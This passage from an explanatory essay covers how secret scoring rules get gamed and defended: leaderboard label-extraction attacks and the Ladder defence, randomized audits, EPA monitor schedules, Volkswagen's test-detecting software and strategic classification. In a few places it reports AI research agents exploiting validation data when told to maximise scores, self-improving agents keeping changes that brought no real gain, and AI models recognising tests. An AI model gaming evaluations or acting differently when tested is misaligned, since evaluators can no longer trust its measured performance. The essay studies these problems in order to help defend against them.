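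This conclusion depends on assumptions that Martonosi and Barnett (2006) state in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* The group must have many members, the profile must judge each of them independently, and the judgments must stay the same from one trip to the next. Intelligence services might notice the connections between members, which would make it harder for the group to find one whom the system overlooks. Martonosi and Barnett also show that probing can reduce the overall danger, because a group that gets discouraging results may call off an attack it would otherwise have tried.

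Their objections make it less certain that profiling is worse than random search, but outsiders can still learn the profile by probing. Martonosi and Barnett also found that improving the basic check for all passengers might do more good than improving the profile. When everyone gets the same check, nobody can find out by probing who will escape it.

### Reusing a hidden test set

In machine-learning competitions, the scoring formula is usually public and the answers are secret. Kaggle, the best-known competition platform, gives contestants test cases without the correct answers, or labels. Contestants submit their predictions, see their score on a public leaderboard, and try again.

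Suppose there are 10,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, and a contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. Each list gets about half the labels right, give or take half a percentage point. If a list scores 49.3%, the contestant flips every answer in it, which makes it 50.7% right. After flipping, the average list is 50.4% right. The contestant then takes a majority vote of the 1,000 lists on each label. Just as a slight bias in a coin shows up over many tosses, the small advantages of the lists add up. With k lists and n labels, the expected score of the final list is roughly

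1/2 + 0.32 × √(k/n)

which here comes to 60%. The contestant has still learned nothing about the subject, and would get 50% on new labels. The organiser would have no reason to suspect bad luck in the choice of labels, because with 10,000 of them an honest score is usually within one point of the truth.

| Random lists submitted | Expected score on the 10,000 hidden labels | Expected score on new labels |
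|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 50% |

(The short formula is too generous once k gets close to n, so the last two rows use a more exact calculation.)

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a version of this attack that throws away the bad lists instead of flipping them. It also shows that rounding the scores offers little protection unless the rounding is very coarse. The attack works as long as the reported scores are accurate to within about 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. For 10,000 labels, that is one percentage point. Kaggle's rounding, to five decimal places, was much finer.

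*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends ranking contestants only on test examples for which they have never seen a score. Kaggle awards prizes this way, using a set of labels that it holds back until the end. This protects the prize money, but the public leaderboard can still be wrong during the competition.

### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, makes the public leaderboard harder to exploit. It tracks the lowest error (share of wrong answers) so far. If a new submission beats this by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new error, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it shows the old one again. Suppose the margin is one percentage point and the lowest error so far is 20%. The leaderboard shows 20% for a submission with an error of 19.5% or 45%, and 19% for one with an error of 18.7%.

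This makes most of the random lists useless to the attacker, who can no longer tell which were slightly better than chance. Even without a margin, only about seven of 1,000 random lists would be expected to beat all the lists before them, because each new record is harder to beat. Blum and Hardt tried the attack with 4,000 labels on a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, and found only a small bias.

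They also proved a limit on the error that holds for any strategy. If the margin is well chosen, the gap between the best error on the leaderboard and the true error of the best submission is, with high probability, at most a constant times

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

The proof works by counting the possible submissions. With a margin of one point, the leaderboard can change only about 100 times, since the error can't fall below zero. This limits how many sequences of reports a contestant could see. Each submission can depend only on the reports so far, so the number of possible submissions is limited too. If there are enough labels, the test set will probably be accurate for all of these submissions at once. The argument holds even if the contestant knows the method and the margin, so only the labels have to be secret, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle.

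The guarantee is weak for small test sets. Ignoring the constant factor, it limits the error to about 0.12 for 1,000 submissions and 10,000 labels, so it doesn't rule out an error as large as the ten points that the random guesser gained. But the limit hardly grows with the number of submissions. At 100,000 submissions it is about 0.13, while an ordinary leaderboard would by then have revealed nearly all the labels. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the guarantee by adding randomness, so that the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3), where n is the number of labels.

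Contestants can weaken the Ladder's protection by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of labels the Ladder needs to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that tracks the best score for each place on the leaderboard instead of for each contestant, which makes extra accounts pointless.

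The Ladder also keeps honest contestants from learning about improvements smaller than the margin. This seems to do little harm. When Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to rerun a Kaggle competition with 1,785 submissions, the rankings came out nearly the same.

### How much damage reuse has done

Even unprotected test sets have usually remained reliable in ordinary use. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the public and final scores in 120 Kaggle competitions. If contestants had been fitting their models to the public labels, the public scores should have been higher than the final ones, but the two were usually close. Even among the top submissions, the gap was typically less than one percentage point. The exceptions included a competition with only 90 public test cases.

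Researchers have also rebuilt two heavily used image-recognition tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with new pictures. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) recount in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* that accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models stayed the same. Accuracy seems to have fallen mainly because the new pictures differed from the old ones, not because researchers had fitted their models to the old tests.

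Fregonara and colleagues then trained 36,000 models and deliberately chose settings such as the learning rate by looking at the test score, which textbooks forbid. This raised scores by 0.1–0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.8 points on a small language test. When every model had this advantage, the rankings barely changed. But when only one model at a time had it, 18 of the 40 overtook another model, so a researcher can still gain from cheating if the others are honest.

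The reassuring studies mostly cover people who were trying to build good models, so they are weak evidence about what a determined cheat could do. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested AI agents that do machine-learning research. With neutral instructions and access only to scores, the agents barely overfitted on any of eight datasets. They did just as well with a form of the Ladder that revealed only whether each model beat the previous best. Bertran and colleagues think the agents overfitted so little because good strategies are simple. A second agent could usually match the first one's results from a description of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is too short to carry many of the test set's quirks. But when the researchers gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the agents exploited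 the data, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the score was more than 10% better than on fresh data.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) studied AI agents that modify themselves and keep the changes that improve their benchmark score. Even with 10,000 test items, one existing method accepted 71 changes that brought no real improvement. A method designed to account for repeated use of the same test accepted none, and its agents ended up performing at least as well.

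The Ladder's protection also weakens when a leaderboard reports several scores. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out that a model can then be the best under many different weightings of the tasks. Each additional way to be the best creates another occasion for the leaderboard to release information. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of test items needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches about the square root of the number of submissions.

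They also attacked copies of four benchmarks for language models, the systems behind chatbots. For each question, their initial entries picked at random between the answers of two existing models. They then combined the most promising entries by majority vote into a final entry. In one version of the experiment, the leaderboard published an overall score only when it was a new record. In the other, it published an entry's scores on all tasks unless some earlier entry was at least as good on every task and better on one. The final entry falsely came first in 1–76% of trials with overall scores, depending on the benchmark, and in 88–100% with task scores. It never came first on fresh questions.

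Requiring a clear margin helped, as the theory of the Ladder predicts. On one benchmark, a margin of half a percentage point cut false wins from 56% to 8% with overall scores, but only from 93% to 67% with task scores. A larger margin would block more false wins but also hide more real progress. Nobody knows yet how often ordinary developers have this problem.

### Replacing a secret before it leaks

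Leaks may matter less if an organisation changes its secret formula often, but changing it costs money, and sometimes the organisation can't afford to do it often. The IRS needs research audits to refit its formula, and an IRS research paper by Bennett lists audits for tax years 1979, 1982, 1985, 1988 and then 2001. When Aczel's book came out in 1995, the newest data from random audits were about seven years old.

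New test sets take a lot of work too, as Roelofs and colleagues note, and they make results harder to compare over time. The new ImageNet pictures were harder than the old ones, even though the researchers had tried to copy the original method, so a model that scores 70% on the new test might be better than one that scores 75% on the old one. Some researchers have proposed benchmarks that change continually, with people adding new cases to challenge the latest models. But researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems have proved that progress on these can stall after a few rounds, according to the institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

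An old formula can stay in use after a new one is introduced. OpenSCHUFA found that SCHUFA was still supplying old versions of its bank score alongside newer ones, so a person's score could depend on which version their bank asked for. What outsiders had learned about an old version would stay useful as long as some banks used it.

A new formula may also be much like the old one, because it still has to be accurate. If missed payments predicted default last year, they probably still do, so the new formula will have to count them too. Passwords and hidden test questions are easier to replace, because an organisation can choose any new password, and knowing the answers to old questions needn't help with new ones.

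The faster outsiders can collect results, the more often the secret has to change. An organiser with an ordinary leaderboard would have to replace all the labels after every ten lists to keep the random guesser's gain below about one percentage point on 10,000 labels. So it makes sense to reveal less with each answer, as the Ladder does, before paying for new labels.

Tax agencies are in a better position, because taxpayers file only once a year and most of them learn only that they weren't audited. Anyone who pools returns from several years may be mixing results from different formulas. So the IRS could stay ahead of someone like Aczel even if it updated its formula fairly infrequently. Website owners can check their position in Google's results at any time, so Google would have to change its formula far more often to stay ahead of them.

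## Publishing the method and hiding only a random draw

Nineteenth-century armies had much the same problem with their codes as tax agencies and search engines have with secret formulas. Many people had to use a code, and replacing it took a lot of work. In 1883, Kerckhoffs proposed in *La cryptographie militaire* that the French army choose an encryption method it could teach openly and keep only the key secret. The key is a word or number, shared by the sender and receiver, that determines how the method scrambles their messages.

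Auguste Kerckhoffs, who taught German in Paris, used part of his article to complain about French military codes. The army relied on a code dictionary, and any officer who carried a copy into battle might lose it to the enemy. Kerckhoffs thought this was why only commanders in chief could use coded messages. He also recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French general Suchet and used it to help retake two towns.

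Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The famous one is that the system must not need secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy gets hold of it. Another is that people can remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like. The cipher should also be unbreakable in practice, work by telegraph, be portable, and be easy to use.

The usual modern argument for Kerckhoffs's principle is that a leaked key is easy to replace, unlike a leaked method. Kerckhoffs himself relied more on the number of people who would have to keep the method secret. He thought it essential that keys could be changed, but warned against counting on this during a long campaign. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, think people often forget the requirement that keys be changeable. The requirement matters because publishing the method only helps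 if the key is easy to replace.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon made the same assumption, that "the enemy knows the system being used", including how likely each key is, but not which key the sender chose. This made the mathematics manageable. Shannon also considered the assumption safe, and realistic in the long run because the enemy will probably find out the system.

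Shannon defended the assumption that the enemy knows the system by treating uncertainty about the system as part of the key. If a codebreaker is unsure which of three ciphers the sender used, for example, the choice of cipher can count as part of the key. By the same reasoning, an organisation with a secret scoring formula is using the formula as its key. The formula is a poor key because the organisation can't easily replace it with a very different one.

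### When disclosure helps the defender

Kerckhoffs's principle seems to conflict with the military habit of hiding everything. The law professor Peter Swire tried to work out when each approach is right. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, considers how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, for example by letting outside experts find and fix weaknesses. This gives four cases, which might look like this for an exam:

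| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: facts that everyone already knows | Open source: how the examiners choose questions at random |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the questions they have chosen | Information sharing: a loophole in the marking scheme |

Disclosing a loophole in an exam is difficult because the same announcement helps teachers who want to close it and students who want to use it. Most disputes about scoring formulas involve this problem. If examiners publish how they choose questions but not which ones they have chosen, outsiders can check that the procedure is fair without learning anything that would help them cheat.

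An earlier draft by Swire (2001), *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, explains why secrecy often works better on a battlefield than on a computer network. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first intruder, but an intruder who survives can walk around it next time and tell others where it is. Secrecy therefore works best when attackers get only one try, learn little from it, and can't share what they learn. Attacks on computers often take few resources and are easy to repeat, and hackers can share the results online.

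The defender can prevent this by filling in some pits and digging others at random between attacks. Even a perfect map of the old pits is then unreliable. Attackers may know that the defender moves the pits, and how often, without knowing where the pits are now.

Moving the pits also avoids a problem that the security expert Adam Shostack raised in *Swire on Disclosure* (2004). He argued that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt, and that defenders who underestimate this will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that it is often hard. An organisation with a fixed secret needs this estimate to know when to replace the secret. If it instead makes a new, independent draw each time, it doesn't need the estimate, because the old draws contain no information about the next one.

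### Random draws in exams and audits

In measurement, the random draw serves as the key. Suppose examiners publish a syllabus and the marking rules, write 5,000 questions, and pick 50 at random on the morning of the exam. A student who has memorised the answers to 200 of the questions can expect only two of them to appear. If the examiners had written only those 200 questions, the same student would get full marks.

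A student who can answer 70% of the 5,000 questions will get about 70% on average, and can raise this average only by learning to answer more of them. The draw adds luck, so with 50 questions this student's mark will usually fall between 57% and 83%. The examiners can calculate this error in advance and halve it by asking four times as many questions. Error from gaming is harder to deal with, because the examiners don't know how large it is and asking more questions of the same kind may not reduce it.

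The random research audits behind the IRS's audit score work in a similar way, since taxpayers can know all about the programme without knowing whose returns it will select. For a hidden draw to survive disclosure like this, three things have to be true:

- The measured party can't predict the draw or discover it before acting.
- The pool is so large that preparing for each item separately costs more than improving the target.
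- The measured party can't tell the cases that the measurer will examine from the rest.

An exam that only measures knowledge can do without the last of these, because students can't produce knowledge they don't have, even when they know they are being tested. But a factory can run its filters just for the day of an inspection, and a driver can slow down just for a speed camera. To measure how people usually behave, the measurer has to keep them from knowing when they are being measured.

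A random draw can also give an accurate measurement without improving anyone's behaviour. Suppose an agency audits 4% of projects at random and finds all the theft in them. The audits give an unbiased estimate of how much officials steal. But an official who cares only about average gains will keep stealing unless the penalty, on top of repayment, is more than 24 times the amount stolen, because the official gets away with it 24 times for every time they are caught.

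### Paying people by the toss of a coin

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham wanted civil service exams to be unpredictable because of how this would affect studying. In 1830, he argued that preventing candidates from knowing which part of the field an exam will cover makes "aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part" (quoted in Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018, *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*).

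Ederer and colleagues study when this works, using a mathematical model of an employee with two tasks. Suppose a shop assistant serves customers and restocks shelves. The employer wants a balance, since full shelves are little use if nobody is at the till. Some assistants find serving easier and others find restocking easier, but only the assistants know which they find easier.

If the employer pays the same for both tasks, each assistant does only the easier one. An assistant who finds restocking 20% harder would be willing to do both if restocking paid 20% more, but the employer doesn't know which assistants those are. Letting assistants choose between a contract that pays extra for restocking and one that pays extra for serving doesn't help, because those who find serving easier will choose the second and then only serve.

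Ederer and colleagues prove that no set of contracts of this type, with rates known in advance, can get both kinds of employee to work on both tasks. This is true even if one task is only very slightly harder. At best, the employer can get one kind of employee to balance the tasks while overpaying the other, or let everyone specialise.

The employer could instead announce that a coin toss at the end of the day will decide which task to pay for. Suppose an assistant can produce ten units of the easier task in a day, a unit of the harder task takes 20% more effort, and the winning task pays $10 a unit. Doing only the easier task brings in either $100 or nothing, with an average of $50. For the same effort, the assistant can produce about 4.5 units of each and be sure of about $45. A risk-averse assistant, who would give up some average pay for more certainty, may prefer the $45. The employer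 doesn't have to know which task the assistant finds harder.

In the full model, the task that loses the toss can still earn something. The winning task pays β per unit and the other pays kβ, where k is between −1 and 1. The harder task takes λ times as much effort per unit, and r measures how risk-averse the employee is. If the employee puts effort a into the easier task and b into the harder one, and does some of both, then

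a + λb = β(1 + k)/(1 + λ)

a − b = ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)]

In the first equation, total effort doesn't depend on how risk-averse the employee is. The second equation shows that a more risk-averse employee divides that effort more evenly between the tasks. The employer can also get a more even split by lowering k, which makes the toss matter more. If k is 1/λ or higher, the toss matters so little that the employee ignores the harder task.

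These are the results when λ is 1.2, β is 1, and the losing task pays nothing:

| Risk aversion (r) | Share of work on the easier task | Cost of the toss, as a share of expected performance pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 71% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 61% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 55% | 0.5% |

The last column is the extra pay that compensates employees for the uncertainty of the toss. It is smaller for more risk-averse employees because they protect themselves by doing similar amounts of both tasks, so the toss makes little difference to their pay.

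Basing pay mostly on one task also means the employer has to pay employees more to accept the risk, even if they balance their work. An employer can't measure work perfectly, so pay depends partly on luck. When both tasks count equally, good luck on one can make up for bad luck on the other. This happens less when one task counts for most of the pay, so employees face more risk.

If the employer cares enough about balance, the coin toss does better than every contract with known rates in three situations. The first is when the tasks are almost equally hard, so balancing them takes little sacrifice. The second is when the employee is very risk-averse and luck has little effect on the measurements. The third is when averaging the measurements would remove almost no luck, because they are very accurate or their errors nearly always go in the same direction.

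The toss does worse than known rates if the employer already knows which task is easier, because the employer can then pay more for the harder one. It also does worse if employees aren't risk-averse enough to do both tasks, or if the employer values balance between the tasks at less than it costs. If the tasks are exactly equally hard, known rates do at least as well as the toss.

These comparisons cover only contracts in which pay rises in a straight line with measured performance. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently complicated contract without a coin toss could do better, but they think it would be hard to describe and understand, so the case for randomness rests partly on its simplicity.

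The model shows a gap in Bentham's argument. A student who cares only about the average mark might skip the hardest chapters and accept the risk of being tested on them. The mark would still be a fair estimate of how much of the syllabus the student knows, but the student wouldn't have studied all of it. A large company may behave like this student if inspectors visit hundreds of its sites, because good and bad draws mostly cancel out.

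Ederer and colleagues also consider jobs with many tasks, where checking only a few at random can save the employer money while still encouraging employees to do all of them. They mention a 2004 proposal by Bevan and Hood to make the assessment of English hospitals less predictable, because hospitals had been gaming published performance indicators. Bevan and Hood compared it to unseen exams, where the safest plan is to study the whole syllabus.

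### Air monitors with a published timetable

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) makes part of its air monitoring predictable. Some monitors record fine particle pollution on only one day in six. According to Law in Action's *When the Cat’s Away the Mice Pollute*, the EPA publishes the dates every year, and 30–50% of about 1,200 monitoring sites reported only every sixth day.

A six-day cycle covers every day of the week equally often, so it would give a reasonable sample if nobody reacted to it. To find out whether anyone did, Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare pollution around the monitors on days when they were on and days when they were off. Weather shouldn't vary with the EPA's schedule, so any regular difference between the two sets of days probably comes from people.

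The air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. Zou attributes this to people temporarily reducing pollution on monitored days, especially in high-pollution periods, when a city was more likely to break federal limits. According to the American Economic Association, the counties with the largest gaps often had a lot of wood product manufacturing or mining.

The EPA could monitor the same number of days and choose them at random, but it would have to consider who learns the dates. Zou found that cities issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the reductions. Local staff who get the random dates in advance could tip off factories or issue warnings themselves. Monitoring every day would remove the need to keep dates secret.

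Even daily monitoring has a weakness if someone can switch the monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether monitors tended to stop recording on days when local governments had forecast bad air. People suspected officials of deliberately shutting down one monitor in Jersey City during a traffic jam in 2013. That monitor took 33% fewer samples on days with bad-air forecasts. Among more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, Mu and colleagues found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

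The EPA's inspector general also found that soot rose by about 4% when some daily monitors went offline, and by 9% at sites that record every third day, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026). This is weaker evidence of gaming than Zou's comparison, because wildfire smoke, for example, might both pollute the air and disable a monitor. But missing readings can bias the average whatever their cause, so an agency shouldn't simply leave them out.

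### Audits of village roads

An unpredictable draw may still have little effect if the chance of selection is small. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested a much higher chance in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, Olken told randomly chosen villages that auditors would definitely come.

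Olken measured theft by comparing what each village said it had spent on its road with an independent estimate of the cost. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and surveyors asked about local prices and wages. Some material always gets lost in construction, so the team also built test roads to find out how much loss to expect without theft.

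On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing. The promise of an audit reduced this by about eight percentage points. Inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials explained their spending, with or without anonymous comment forms, had little effect on average.

Almost 20% of the spending was still missing in villages that knew auditors were coming. The auditors mostly found procedural faults, which wouldn't be enough to prove a crime, and prosecutions were rare. Officials had more to fear from the village meeting where the auditors read out their findings. The audits also led project officials to give more jobs to their relatives, which suggests that some corruption shifted to forms an audit was less likely to find.

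Olken's trial compared a small chance of an audit with near certainty, and near certainty worked better. It didn't compare a secret draw with a public one, since the selected villages knew they had been selected. Auditing every village would have cost much more. An agency that can afford only a few audits has to set penalties high enough to deter, or concentrate on the most likely offenders.

If an agency audits only likely offenders, people who learn what makes them look suspicious can avoid it. Purely random audits don't have this problem, but they tend to bring in less money per return, as the IRS's research audits did. An agency can combine the two, using random audits to measure how much the targeted ones miss and to give everyone some chance of being audited.

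### Volkswagen and the recognisable test

Volkswagen's diesel cars could recognise an emissions test. In the standard laboratory test, a car stood on rollers while a driver followed a published pattern of speeds for a fixed time. Regulators published the pattern so that every manufacturer faced the same test, but the pattern also made the test easy to distinguish from ordinary driving. Another sign was that the wheels turned while the steering wheel hardly moved.

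Volkswagen's software used signs like these to turn the emission controls fully on during a test and weaken them on the road. According to the EPA, some models then emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Choosing cars at random for the laboratory or changing the date of the test wouldn't have caught this, because every car with the software would have passed on any day. The software could detect a test because the conditions differed from ordinary driving, and some AI models can now recognise tests for a similar reason. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen by putting portable equipment in diesel cars and driving them on public roads, where two Volkswagens emitted far more than they had in the laboratory.

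The EPA responded in 2015 by telling manufacturers that it would add tests under other driving conditions, without saying exactly which. In 2017, the European Union began requiring road tests for new models in addition to the laboratory test. A car now has to drive through towns, on country roads and on motorways with measuring equipment attached. The rules are public, but the traffic, weather and exact route vary.

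This makes cheating harder, because software that cleans the exhaust whenever a drive might be a road test has to clean it during a lot of ordinary driving too. But the European rules set limits on conditions such as temperature and altitude for a valid test. A manufacturer can still let emissions rise on a very cold day or a high mountain road, where it knows the test doesn't apply.

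## Public formulas that allow for manipulation

A lender that scores every applicant on the same few facts cannot vary its test unpredictably, as emissions regulators can, but it can publish a formula that already allows for faking. The formula sets the bar so high that only people who deserve approval find it worthwhile to reach.

Computer scientists call the study of such formulas strategic classification. Hardt and colleagues describe it as a game in which the decision-maker moves first by publishing a rule and committing to it. People then change their features if approval is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. The decision-maker applies the rule to the changed features, but a decision counts as correct only if it is right for the person's original features.

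### A cutoff that takes faking into account

Suppose a lender gives each applicant a score for creditworthiness. The scores follow a standard normal curve, so the average is 0 and about 95% of applicants fall between −2 and 2. Applicants whose true score is 0 or more are qualified. Each applicant gains 2 from approval and loses 1 for each point that faking adds to the score, so nobody will fake more than two points.

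If the lender publishes a cutoff of 0, everyone above −2 gets in. The lender wrongly approves all the applicants between −2 and 0, who make up 48% of the total.

If the published cutoff is 2 instead, someone with a true score of 0.5 has to inflate it by 1.5, which is worth it, but someone at −0.5 would have to inflate theirs by 2.5, which isn't. The cutoff sorts people perfectly, even though everyone knows it and nearly half of them fake their scores.

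The same reasoning works for rules with many features if the cost of faking has a form that Hardt and colleagues call separable. The cost of changing from profile x to profile y is then

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

where c₂(y) is how expensive the new profile is and c₁(x) is how far the old one goes towards paying for it. A family with 50 books, for example, only has to buy another 50 to show a school 100. With costs like these, whether someone can afford to reach an accepted profile depends on a single number, c₁(x). However complicated the rule is, it ends up approving everyone above some level of c₁. The decision-maker only has to find the best level, which it can estimate from past cases.

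Other kinds of cost can make the problem much harder. Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast method that always works. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still describes finding the best rule as computationally intractable.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Spammers lose money when they make their messages look more innocent, since a message without its link to malware no longer works. The method beat a standard one even when spammers gamed it only a little and the estimated costs were somewhat wrong. But the researchers modelled the spammers' reactions rather than observing them.

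### The burden on qualified people

Under the lender's perfect cutoff, about 95% of qualified applicants have to fake a higher score to get a loan they already deserve, because their true scores are below 2. On average they spend 1.28 on faking, almost two-thirds of what the loan is worth to them, whereas they would spend nothing if the cutoff were 0.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) examines the trade-off in making rules harder to game. Such rules are usually stricter, so people who were already qualified must also meet a higher standard.

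The burden is also uneven if faking costs some people more. Suppose each faked point costs half the applicants 2 instead of 1, perhaps because they have less money or know fewer tricks, so they can fake only one point. A public cutoff of 2 then shuts out everyone in this group with a true score below 1, including 68% of its qualified members. A cutoff of 1 would treat this group correctly but let in people from the other group with true scores as low as −1. Either way, the lender misjudges 17% of all applicants, and no other public cutoff does better.

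A secret formula could do better here if it stayed secret. A lender that hid a cutoff of 0 so well that nobody faked would make no mistakes. Hardt and colleagues warn about leaks but acknowledge that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for good decisions.

### The price of opacity

A cautious lender might try to get the benefits of both approaches by choosing the strict cutoff and keeping it secret. Ghalme and colleagues call such a lender an optimistic firm, because it hopes people's guesses about the rule will be close enough not to matter.

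In the earlier example, where faking costs everyone 1 a point, the lender could hide its cutoff of 2. If applicants guess that it is 1.9, qualified people below 1.9 fake just enough to reach that score, and the lender refuses them. It also refuses people between 1.9 and 2, who think they are safe and do nothing. It therefore wrongly refuses everyone between 0 and 2, or 48% of applicants. If applicants guess 2.1, most qualified people aim slightly too high and get in. The lender then wrongly refuses only the 4% of applicants between 0 and 0.1, who give up because they think reaching the cutoff would cost more than approval is worth.

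Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the error of a hidden rule minus the error of the same rule when it is public:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Let f be the real rule, f̂ the rule people believe is in use, and err(f, f̂) the share of people whom f misjudges when they respond to f̂. The cutoff of 2 makes no errors when it is public, so keeping it secret raises the error rate by 48 percentage points if people guess 1.9 and by 4 points if they guess 2.1.

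A guess of 1.9 for the real cutoff of 2 is very accurate by ordinary standards, since only 0.6% of applicants score between the two before anyone fakes. But people who fake aim for the lowest score they think will be enough, so nearly half the applicants end up in this gap. The people whose result changes because of the wrong guess form what Ghalme and colleagues call the enlargement set, which runs from 0 to 2 for a guess of 1.9 and from 0 to 0.1 for a guess of 2.1.

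Everyone in the enlargement set would be approved if the rule were public but is rejected when it is hidden. People who know the rule will change their profiles to ones it accepts whenever they can, so hiding it can only lead to more rejections. These rejections reduce accuracy if the people are qualified and improve it if they aren't.

Hiding a rule makes it less accurate whenever the enlargement set's share of the population is more than twice the public rule's error rate. The public rule would have wrongly approved any unqualified people in the set, so their share of the population can't be larger than that error rate. If the set is more than twice that size, most of the people in it must be qualified, and the hidden rule wrongly rejects them. For example, if a public rule misjudges 5% of people, hiding it makes it less accurate whenever more than 10% of people lose their approval because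 they guessed the rule wrong.

Secrecy can also help, especially if the rule would be too lenient when public. These are the lender's error rates for both cutoffs:

| What applicants do | Hidden or public cutoff of 0 | Hidden or public cutoff of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Know the cutoff | 48% | 0% |
| Guess 0.1 too low | 0% | 48% |
| Guess 0.1 too high | 47% | 4% |
| Don't fake at all | 0% | 48% |

If the hidden cutoff is 0 and applicants guess that it is −0.1, every unqualified person who fakes falls just short of the cutoff. Ghalme and colleagues found a similar benefit from secrecy in a simulation where applicants came from two overlapping normal distributions. The hidden rule did better than the public one no matter how many past decisions the applicants had seen.

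The price of opacity measures the harm from hiding a rule designed to be public, so it doesn't compare the best public rule with the best hidden one. The bottom row of the table shows this limitation. A lender that expected secrecy to stop all faking would never choose a cutoff of 2, which wrongly refuses 48% of people even if they are all honest.

In *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016) divide the error of the best public rule when people game it by the error the decision-maker would have if nobody did. They assume that secrecy prevents all gaming, although campaigns such as OpenSCHUFA show that people do try to work out hidden formulas.

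A lender with a hidden rule can't easily choose between the two cutoffs, because it doesn't know what applicants will guess. If it knew they were aiming for 1.9, it could lower its cutoff from 2 to 1.9 and reduce its error from 48% to 4%. Ghalme and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who knows how people will respond to each possible rule can learn a good rule from data, even if the rule is hidden. They consider such knowledge unrealistic. Publishing the rule solves the problem because the decision-maker then knows what people believe about it.

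### Simulations with loan data

Ghalme and colleagues ran a simulation with the same normal curve and faking costs, in which each applicant learned from a sample of other people's scores and results. The price of opacity was about 50 points with very small samples and about 30 points with samples of around 100. It barely fell further with larger samples, even though applicants' guesses were very accurate by then, probably because applicants who guess even slightly too low still fail.

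The researchers also used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. The rule had six features, including credit card utilisation and length of credit history. When the rule was public, the robust method was almost as accurate as an ordinary method on data that nobody had changed. Hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points when applicants had seen few past decisions, and by about four when they had seen 4,096.

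When applicants had few past decisions to learn from, the hidden rule was about as inaccurate as it would have been if nobody had changed anything. Much of the nine-point loss in accuracy may therefore come from a needlessly strict rule, and a lender relying on secrecy could use a less strict one. The applicants were also simulated, and the rule predicted Prosper's own credit grades, not whether people repaid.

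In the simulation, wrong guesses about the hidden rule hurt creditworthy applicants. When applicants had little information, the rule refused roughly half of the creditworthy people it would have approved if they had known the rule. Ghalme and colleagues also let people learn from their contacts, and their contacts' contacts, on Prosper's social network. One woman's real features were good enough for a loan, but all except one of the people she could learn from had bad results. She changed her features to avoid the same fate, and the rule refused her because of the change.

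### A phone experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to test a robust public formula. Many Kenyans get small loans from apps that judge them by how they use their phones, and these apps are a tempting target for manipulation. In a later version of the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), they recount a Bloomberg story about a man who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's approval rules, then took $30,000 in one day and vanished.

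Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so they built an app that recorded people's phone use and paid them according to their predicted income, reasoning test score, or overall phone activity.

The researchers began with weeks in which people had no reason to change their behaviour. In other weeks, they offered each participant a random payment for one behaviour, such as three Kenyan shillings for every text sent. The size of the response showed how hard each behaviour was to fake.

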